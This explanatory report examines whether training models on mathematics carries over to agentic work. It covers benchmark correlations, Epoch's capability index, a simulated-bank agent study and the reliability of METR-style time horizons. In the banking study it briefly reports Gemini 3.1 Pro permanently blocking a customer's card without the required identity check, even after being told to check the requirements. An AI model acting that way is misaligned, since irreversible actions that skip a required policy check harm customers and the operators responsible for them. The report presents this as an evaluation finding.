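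Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised all 12 scores. Supervised fine-tuning raised most of the mathematics scores by nearly as much but lowered seven scores, including all four in the last group. The transferability index was about 80 for other reasoning and 29 for the last group after reinforcement learning, compared with 69 and −41 after supervised fine-tuning.

The index makes the transfer look larger than it was because it uses relative gains. The rise in ACPBench from 10.7% to 65.4% counts as a gain of 511% and supplies almost nine-tenths of the total for other reasoning. CoQA inflates the last group's total in the same way. A score of 10.7% on a multiple-choice test suggests that the raw model often failed to answer in the required form, and training may have fixed little more than that. Supervised fine-tuning raised the ACPBench score even further, which is consistent with this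 explanation. On the other tests outside mathematics, reinforcement learning brought gains of between 0.8 and 15.1 points. The smallest gain was in following instructions. That test has about 500 prompts and a standard error of roughly 2 points, so the ability may not have changed.

Supervised training also changed the model's writing more than reinforcement learning did. Huan and colleagues asked both copies for an email resigning from a job and counted the word fragments that the raw model would have ranked lower. The copy trained by reinforcement learning had 14. The supervised copy had 158, many of them "Wait" and "Hmm", which suit a long calculation better than a short email. A later conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the better transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from text it has written itself. It finds this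 benefit with both reinforcement learning and supervised learning.

None of the 12 tests involves agentic work. On ACPBench, which the paper describes as a test of "agent planning", the model only chose from listed answers about planning problems and never had to carry out a plan or recover from a mistake.

### Later results

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues repeated the training on nearly the same problems with two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Reinforcement learning made both better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. The model family may not be the only cause, because Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen had not. Either way, the Qwen result in the table above does not apply to reinforcement learning in general.

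Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by treating each answer as a choice of method followed by a choice of steps to carry it out. In their account, training on mathematics mainly changes how often a model chooses each method. Suppose an untrained model would use method A 50% of the time on a new task, B 30% and C 20%, and that training on similar problems rewarded only A and B. In their simplified theory, the shares become 62.5%, 37.5% and zero. The model improves if the new task needs A or B and fails completely if it needs C.

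Their measurements on Qwen partly fit this account. Across 240 questions, the average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. However, about 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the untrained model. Those methods may have been rare before training, or new.

The narrowing can reduce the number of problems a model solves over many attempts. On most tests that Cheng and colleagues examined, especially in mathematics, the trained model did better than the untrained one on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when both had 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the untrained Qwen rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

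The case against supervised fine-tuning has also weakened. When Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, varied the wording of the instructions and included worked reasoning in the training examples, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on puzzles such as Sokoban and arithmetic games. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that performance in other fields first fell during supervised fine-tuning, then recovered and improved if training went on long enough. Huan and colleagues trained their supervised copy for one and a half passes through its data, so they may have stopped too early.

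Few experiments have tested transfer to agentic work. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compared four training mixtures, and the one combining mathematics with games did best on a simulated household and a simulated web shop. There is also some evidence of transfer in the opposite direction. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) trained a small model only on household tasks. Its method gave the best average scores in mathematics and science of the versions compared, while training the model to imitate expert actions lowered its science score by 6.9 points. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that most open research on such training still uses a single field, typically code or mathematics, and reports gains in that field.

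### What small open models can show

The models that Huan and colleagues list have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger. Experiments on small models can show that a large gain in mathematics need not bring gains elsewhere, and that the training method affects the outcome, but they can't show how much transfer to expect in a model like Astra. Size alone may affect transfer. When one developer applied the same supervised method to models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, the transferability index for tasks that need little reasoning was −166 for the smaller model and −37 for the larger.

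The leading companies also don't train on mathematics alone. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) trained models on six fields and found that an even mixture gave better results in every field than training on any single one. If a commercial model is good at both mathematics and office work, that may be because its developer trained it on both. Outsiders can't distinguish this from transfer without knowing the training mixture, which companies seldom publish.

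### General reasoning or separate skills

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, told Metz that AI lacks general intelligence and instead has "a lot of different skills". On this view, reinforcement learning on mathematics adds one more skill, and a company that wants good office agents has to train them on office work. The same training moved Qwen and Gemma in opposite directions, and mixed training worked better than training in a single field. Both results support his view.

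Chollet's own benchmark has become weaker evidence for his position. ARC-AGI-3, which he released in March 2026, consists of game-like puzzles without instructions. Ordinary people can solve them all, but the leading models at first scored below 1%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. The rise could come from better general reasoning or from practice on similar puzzles.

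OpenAI's claim that its unreleased model is more capable overall fits the general view, but the company has published no scores outside mathematics to support it. The best public evidence for this view comes from small models. In Huan and colleagues' controlled experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved programming and science answers. *Verifiable Process Rewards* likewise found that mathematics training accounted for most of its models' improvement on seven tests of general reasoning.

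A skill may fail to carry over even within mathematics. *OMEGA*, a 2025 benchmark by Sun, Hu and colleagues, used problems generated from 40 templates to control how far the test problems differed from the training problems. Some test problems were harder versions of familiar ones, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after training on an 8-sided one. Others required the model to combine two methods it had learned separately, or to replace a familiar method with a different one.

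*OMEGA* (Dziri, 2025) reports results for small Qwen models after reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems in each setting. Accuracy rose by an average of 38 percentage points on familiar problems and by 19 points on moderately harder ones. The models still struggled to combine two methods even when they had mastered both, and accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new method.

OMEGA no longer shows the limits of the best models, which have since solved open research problems. Whether they used new methods is less clear. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famous open problem can be solved with a small change to a known method, and that experts need time to judge how new a solution is.

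The two views lead to different predictions about OpenAI's unreleased model. If its mathematical training improved its reasoning in general, it should do better than Astra at office work even without extra training in it. If the training added a separate skill, any improvement at office work should depend on how much of that work OpenAI trained it on.

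## How well specialised scores predict agentic scores

Among released models, those with high scores in mathematics and science are generally also the best agents, and a single number for each model accounts for most of the differences in benchmark scores. Predictions based on that number can still be far off, and nearly all the evidence comes from general-purpose models.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

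The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number for general capability. Its method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it allows examiners to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

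Epoch estimates all three quantities together from a large table of scores. To fix the scale, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

Once a model has an ECI, the formula gives an expected score on any other benchmark on the scale, including agentic ones. This assumes that the model has no particular strengths or weaknesses. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

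### How much one dimension explains

The simplest evidence for a single scale is that different benchmarks rank models similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, as between benchmarks in the same category (0.68 versus 0.79).

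Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores across all the benchmarks, called the first component, that captures the most variation between models. If 12 benchmarks measured 12 unrelated abilities, the first component would capture little more than a twelfth of the variation. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, found that the first component captured 79% in July 2026, across 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations (a model run at two reasoning settings counts as two).

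*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method and reached a similar figure, attributing 75% of the variation among 156 models to one factor. Both analyses use scores from the same leaderboard, so they are not independent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributed only about half of the variation to one factor, using a wider range of benchmarks and estimating many missing scores. Even half is a large share, comparable to that in human intelligence tests, where the first component typically captures 40% to 60% of the variation, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

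Part of the pattern is progress over time, because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, and its interval includes zero.

### What a correlation of 0.8 leaves open

A correlation of 0.8 between mathematics scores and agentic scores sounds strong. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in agentic scores that mathematics scores explain, which is 64%. The other 36% is unexplained, and the typical size of a prediction error, in the root-mean-square sense, is

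√(1 − 0.8²) = √0.36 = 0.6 standard deviations

Suppose both kinds of score have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a model scores 20 points above average in mathematics. Its expected agentic score is 0.8 × 20 = 16 points above average, with a typical error of 6 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of such models will have agentic scores between 4 points above average, which is ordinary, and 28 points above average, which is exceptional.

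The correlation also depends on which models are in the comparison. Suppose a buyer considers only this season's leading models, and their mathematics scores have half the usual spread. The relation between the two scores stays the same, but mathematics now accounts for a spread of only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 standard deviations in agentic scores, while the errors still have a spread of 0.6. The correlation becomes

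0.4 / √(0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.4 / √0.52 ≈ 0.55

Mathematics scores now explain about 31% of the variation instead of 64%, although the predictions are as accurate as before. Epoch AI points out the same effect in its own data. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order. A high correlation across many years of models is therefore little help in choosing between two models released in the same month.

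### Predicting agentic scores directly

Zhu also tested how well other benchmarks predict scores on agentic and professional work. Four of the 12 benchmarks covered such work, including command-line tasks and customer service in a simulated bank. Zhu hid one of the four at a time and predicted its scores from each model's average on the other 11. These averages explained 77% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of just under half a standard deviation.

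That is better than a correlation of 0.8 would give, but the other 11 benchmarks included the remaining three on agentic and professional work. A test that hid all four at once would show more directly what specialised scores can predict, but Zhu did not run one. Release timing and scale alone explained 46%.

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) used 100 questions, all non-agentic, from 19 cheap benchmarks to predict scores on four agentic benchmarks, three of which test software engineering. For each of 14 models, they chose the questions and fitted the prediction using the other 13 models. The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average and were right about which of two models scored higher in 84% of pairs.

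A small prediction error does not guarantee an accurate ranking. On SWE-bench Verified, the average error was 2.1 points, the lowest of the four, but the rank correlation was also the lowest, at 0.67. One would expect this if the models' scores were close together, since any guess near the average would be nearly right but small errors would change the order.

The questions that best predicted agentic scores didn't always resemble the agentic tasks. SWE-bench Verified involves repairing code from written descriptions, yet 65 of the 100 questions chosen to predict its scores tested visual understanding. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separated the leading models most sharply, while most of the models could already answer the coding questions. Visual questions may therefore predict coding scores because the companies with the strongest models are good at both. Song and colleagues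 warn that prediction errors may grow for a model trained substantially differently from the 14 they used.

### Mathematics and agentic skill as separate dimensions

Epoch AI also looked for patterns in the variation that the first component left unexplained. The second component had positive weights on agentic benchmarks, including The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), a test of computer use. It had negative weights on two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). Among models with the same general capability, those that were better at agentic work tended to be worse at vision and advanced mathematics.

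The five models at the agentic end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Epoch jokingly named the component "Claudiness". It was only slightly larger than a component from random data would be, and these models are now several generations old.

Later analyses give mixed support for a separate agentic dimension. Under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance for counting factors, the agentic and professional benchmarks did not form a separate factor. Predictions from three factors explained 81% of the variation in these benchmarks' scores, compared with 77% for predictions from a single average. This small advantage disappeared with another family of prediction methods.

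The evidence is clearer that models' performance in mathematics can differ from their performance in other subjects. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) found that performance in most exam subjects depended on nearly the same general trait, with college mathematics and physics the clearest exceptions. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) compared models' final mathematics scores with their scores on the skills needed to do mathematics as agents. GLM-4.7 had a very high final score but poor agentic scores, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar final scores but clearly different agentic ones. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often final and agentic scores differ.

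### Fifteen models in a simulated bank

In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined both the steps and the final result of agentic work. They used the banking tasks in τ²-Bench, in which an agent uses a bank's tools to serve a simulated customer and must follow the bank's policies. Fifteen models from eight developers each completed 96 or 97 runs.

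Each model has a foundational profile, made up of seven scores from tests outside the bank:

| Ability | Test |
|---|---|
| Task understanding | MultiChallenge (long conversations) |
| Information selection | MRCR (finding the right items in a long text) |
| Knowledge use | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) |
| Context integration | LongBench v2 (questions about long documents) |
| Reasoning | GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) |
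| Self-monitoring | Whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones |
| Constrained expression | IFBench (following exact instructions) |

The operation profile describes how the model worked in the bank. Its seven scores cover interpreting the customer's goal, keeping track of the situation, planning, choosing actions, monitoring progress, recovering from mistakes and stopping at the right time. An AI grader without access to the model's name or the task's result scored each operation 0 if the model failed to meet the requirements, 0.5 if it partly met them and 1 if it fully met them. Operations that could not be observed in a run did not count. Each score in the profile is the average for that operation, multiplied by 100.

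Guo and colleagues then used regression to predict operation scores from foundational profiles. They left out one developer's models at a time, fitted the regression to the rest and predicted the missing scores. They define the capability realisation gap as

gap = observed operation score − predicted operation score

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest predicted overall score of the 15 models (68.5) but the second-lowest observed score (54.8), 13.7 points below its prediction. The three Claude models scored 5.5 to 8.0 points higher than predicted.

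The researchers used the same procedure to predict each model's average score on the banking tasks:

| Basis for the prediction | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the other developers' models | 8.5 | – | 0% |
| Foundational profile | 6.9 | 0.42 | 38% |
| Operation profile | 4.8 | 0.69 | 70% |
| Both profiles | 4.6 | 0.78 | 73% |

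Adding the operation profile to the foundational one cut the average error by a third. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the operation and task scores come from the same runs, and a model that often chose the wrong action would usually have failed the task too. Testers must run the model as an agent to get an operation profile, so the profile can't replace an agentic test.

The link between foundational and operation scores depends heavily on one model. MiniMax M3 had by far the lowest scores for task understanding and information selection, and the lowest overall operation score. The regression reduced the squared error in the overall operation score by 37% across all 15 models, but only about 13% across the 14 models other than MiniMax M3.

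The result also depends on a setting that limits how much weight the regression can give to each test. Guo and colleagues chose its value after trying several on the full set of models. When they chose it using only the training models, the average error for the overall operation score was 8.0 points, compared with 4.5 in the main analysis. Guessing the average score gave an error of 5.9 points. Fifteen models are too few to estimate the relation precisely with seven predictors.

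The gaps look more reliable. When the researchers split the tasks into two groups and calculated each model's gap in both, the rank correlation between the results was 0.80, although the interval ran from 0.30 to 0.84. They also started three models from identical points in earlier conversations. In a stolen-card case, Gemini 3.1 Pro permanently blocked the card without the required identity check in every repetition. It did so even with an added instruction to check the requirements first. GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 avoided this mistake but left the card unprotected in their first step.

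The study covers only banking, and no human graders independently checked the operation scores. Its foundational profile includes no separate mathematics test, so the study cannot show how a model specialised in mathematics would do in the bank.

### Whether the pattern would hold for one unusual model

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, which is close to Chollet's view, each ability needs separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

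The deep and contingent worlds differ when a developer concentrates on one field, such as mathematics. In the deep world the usual relation between scores still holds, but in the contingent world agentic scores predicted from mathematics scores are too high. Epoch AI takes Claude's profile as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. In the training experiments on small models, gains in mathematics also carried over only partly.

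Krakauer looked for signs that specialisation had weakened the general pattern. On four question-and-answer and coding benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after September 2024, when companies began to sell models trained to reason at length. These groups are small, and a narrower spread of scores could also have produced some of the fall, as in the calculation above.

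How a company runs a model can have the same effect as specialised training. The Navier–Stokes proof, for example, used far more computing than the runs that produced the ordinary scores in these correlations.

Specialised scores could still predict agentic scores for OpenAI's unreleased model as they usually do, even if the relation between them is contingent. OpenAI sells general-purpose products, so it has a commercial reason to improve the model at office work as well as mathematics.

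### The gap as a residual

A residual is the difference between an observed value and the value that a regression predicts. The gap for one model can be defined in this way:

gap = observed agentic score − (a + b × specialised score)

Here a and b come from a regression across other models with scores on both tests. A negative gap means the model did worse at agentic work than models with the same specialised score usually do. If there are several specialised tests, each has its own b.

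In the earlier example, a model 20 points above average in mathematics should be 16 points above average at agentic work. If it is only 10 points above, its gap is −6, which is the size of a typical error and needs no special explanation. If it is only 2 points above, its gap is −14, more than twice the typical error. That would be reasonable evidence that the model is unusual, if its mathematics score lies within the range of the models in the regression.

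*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) applies the same idea to two real benchmarks, but in the opposite direction. It uses scores on SWE-bench Verified to predict scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. One model scored 80.8 on SWE-bench Verified, so its predicted GPQA Diamond score was 46.4 + 0.513 × 80.8 ≈ 87.9. It actually scored 91.3, a residual of +3.4, which means it did slightly better on the science test than predicted.

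Epoch also publishes a separate ECI for mathematics. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, so it is better at mathematics than at other things. Because the overall score already includes the mathematics benchmarks, the gap between the model's mathematics and its other abilities is more than five points. Five points can matter a good deal. Between an ECI of 145 and 150, the expected score rises from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

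A different harness can also produce a gap. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) predicted agents' scores on whole benchmarks from some of the tasks. The best predictions explained 90% of the variation in ordinary tests but 65% when the agents used a harness absent from the training data. Rankings held up better than scores, as in the rebuilt ImageNet test. Ndzomga's rank correlations were at least 0.90. But a gap in points is meaningful only if the models use comparable harnesses.

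Residuals measure a model relative to other models. In an ordinary regression they average zero across the models used to fit it, so if every model is strong at mathematics and poor at office work, all of them could still have small residuals. A residual of zero means that a model is as good an agent as models with its specialised scores usually are, which may not be good enough for an employer.

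Both scores in the formula are missing for OpenAI's unreleased model. The number of open problems it solved cannot easily replace the mathematics score, because the regression needs results from many models on the same problems.

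## Why long tasks fail more often than short ones

In a week of office administration, most actions have to be right the first time. A model that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks, because each step is another chance to go wrong.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent succeeds at each one with probability s, whatever happened at the others. The chance of completing the task is

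P(success) = s^n

If steps are independent and a single error fails the task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. The first agent has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and the second a 693-step task. On a benchmark of single steps, they would score 99% and 99.9%, so they would look almost equally reliable.

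Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake at 1% of steps but repairs 80% of them, only 0.2% of steps ruin the task. The chance of finishing 100 steps then rises from 37% to about 82% (0.998^100). A model working with Lean has this advantage because Lean reports every error in a proof.

An agent can repair a mistake only if it notices the mistake and can reverse it. Suppose half of its mistakes can't be repaired, because they are emails sent to the wrong person or wrong dates that nothing in the calendar flags. If the agent repairs 80% of the other half, 0.6% of steps ruin the task and the chance of finishing falls to 55%.

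The chance can even drop below the original 37%, because an agent bases later decisions on a record of its earlier work, and a misleading early note can make those decisions worse. If the success rate per step is 99% for the first 50 steps and 98% for the next 50, the agent finishes the task 22% of the time.

Steps also differ in difficulty. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) treats the chance of completing an agentic task as a product of separate success rates, so one weak step limits the whole. If an agent has a 99.9% chance at each of 99 steps and a 50% chance at the last one, it completes the task 45% of the time. Making it perfect at the 99 easy steps would raise this only to 50%. Improving an agent's mathematics therefore helps little if its weak step is deciding which supplier to pay first. An employer can give that step to a person, but Coey points out that some jobs are hard to divide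 this way.

### One success or a perfect record

Repeated attempts raise pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, but lower pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass^k = p^k

For a task with a 70% success rate and five attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 0.3^5 ≈ 99.8%, while pass^5 is 0.7^5 ≈ 17%.

In research mathematics, one correct attempt can be enough, so the useful measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An employer whose agent pays invoices every day needs a high pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, unless somebody reviews each payment before it goes out. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assistance from automation in this way. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful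 assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks, as with Astra's attempts at the Erdős problems, and these differences affect both pass^k and pass@k. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research institute that tests AI models, gives an example. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

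If "sometimes" means half the time, GPT-5 averages 50% on these tasks. It solves about 66% of them at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and about 34% all five times (pass^5). If it had a 50% chance on every task, those figures would be 97% and 3%. Repeated attempts therefore help less than a uniform 50% chance would suggest, but the agent is also more dependable than its average implies. An employer could safely use it for the tasks it always solves if there were a way to recognise them in advance.

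### How METR measures task length

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The current set, which METR (2026) introduced in January, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean time of the successful attempts at a task as its length.

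An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve relates success to the logarithm of task length, and one way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80%, which happens when (t/h)^β = 1/4.

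A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. For the same reason, the 88 hours that thousands of agents spent on the Navier–Stokes problem isn't a time horizon for OpenAI's unreleased model.

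### Testing a constant failure rate

The simplest explanation of why long tasks fail is that every minute of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. This is the s^n formula with minutes in place of steps, and it gives

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

The 80% horizon should then be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit this prediction. Its 50% horizon on METR's original set of 170 tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes. With a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes, but the measured value was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The two measured horizons imply a β of about 0.58, which gives the last column below.

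| Human time for the task | Success at a constant failure rate | Success on a logistic curve through the measured horizons |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

Opus 4.5 failed short tasks more often than a constant failure rate predicts, and the curve implies that it would fail very long tasks less often than predicted. We would expect this pattern if tasks of the same length differ greatly in what they require. Some short tasks contain a step that the model can't do, while some long ones consist of many steps that it does well. GPT-5 always solved some tasks and never solved others, which also fits this explanation.

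The mismatch may be smaller than it looks. The interval around the 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. If the true value were 110 minutes, a constant failure rate would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, although the measured 80% horizon would probably be shorter too. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, a technique that tends to flatten a fitted curve, and that mistake may partly explain the low 80% figure.

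OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows a similar pattern in its estimates of how often agents completed research tasks inside the company without help. In October, they succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. If the failure rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so agents would have completed only about 21% of the longer tasks. In March, they completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, compared with the roughly 5% that a constant failure rate would predict.

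The kind of work affected success more than the length of the task did. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. These figures are OpenAI's own estimates, and its longer tasks may differ from its shorter ones in ways other than length.

Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes lies within this flat stretch, so a small change in the model's success rate there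 could move that horizon a long way.

### The longest horizons

The uncertainty has grown along with the horizons:

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | about 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | about 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first two values come from the newer set of tasks, before the March correction. The third comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the set contains few very long tasks and the strongest models solve most of it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if it has tasks the model fails.

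In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, gives its horizon as up to 16 hours, but METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model with a reported horizon of 20 hours therefore may not be better than one with 16. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes AI R&D-relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

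The human times are also uncertain. Only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more have measured times, and METR uses estimates for the others. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to include this uncertainty, which widened the intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the trend is more dependable than any one model's horizon.

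A well-measured horizon would still be weak evidence about office work. METR expects horizons to vary greatly between fields, and its human experts knew as little about each project as a new employee would. Its tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin notes METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks are "punishing". In most of them, an agent that makes a mistake can try something else, as it can with a proof, but it may not be able to do so after emailing the wrong guest.

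### Consistency from one run to the next

In most of the agent benchmarks that Ndzomga analysed, each agent attempted each task only once, so the results can't show whether it would succeed at the same task again. Rabanser and colleagues therefore had each agent attempt each task five times. They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

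Where a model had a setting for randomness, they turned it down to zero. The remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding and server load. They measured consistency as

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task that the agent passes five times or fails five times counts as 1, a task it passes four times counts as 0.36, and one it passes three times counts as 0.04.

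Consistency was low for all the models, and even the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models know more ways to solve a task, so their behaviour varies more. The consistency formula may also contribute, because a small model that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score, while a larger model that sometimes solves it scores lower.

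### Rewording and self-knowledge

To test robustness to rewording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. For example, "cancel my subscription" might become "end my plan". They divided each agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording. Many models did worse when the wording changed, although the latest were generally somewhat better. The researchers also introduced technical faults, such as failed tool calls, with a probability of 20%. Most models coped well with these, so an office agent may handle a broken connection better than a colleague's unusual phrasing.

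The agents also rated their confidence after each task. Rabanser and colleagues checked these ratings for calibration (whether agents succeed at about 80% of the tasks they rate 80%) and discrimination (whether successes get higher ratings than failures). An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks and rates every one 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which results to check.

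Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse. This makes it harder to give an agent only the tasks it always solves, at least if the employer relies on the agent to identify them.

These findings come from two benchmarks, each run with one harness. A different harness could change the results, for example by making the agent check its work before it finishes.

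### Does reliability rise with capability?

Raising an agent's success rate guarantees reliability only when the rate gets close to 100%. An agent with a 99% chance of solving each task has a pass^5 of 95% and a consistency score of 0.96. At lower success rates, an agent can solve more tasks without becoming more consistent.

The evidence for improvement is strongest for calibration and following rules. Recent models broke τ-bench's rules much less often than older ones, and the most capable model from each company had the best record. An AI grader judged the violations, which adds some uncertainty. The most common remaining violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench over 24 months but barely at all on GAIA.

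METR's horizons also support part of the optimistic view. METR reports very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. METR says it has no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

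Even if the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, reliable performance comes later. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was almost 11 times its 80% horizon, a difference of about 3.4 doublings. METR estimated in January that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate, models would take about ten months to go from completing tasks of nearly five hours half the time to completing them 80% of the time. But Opus 4.5 is evidence against the two horizons rising together, because The Decoder describes its 80% horizon as about the same as that of older models.

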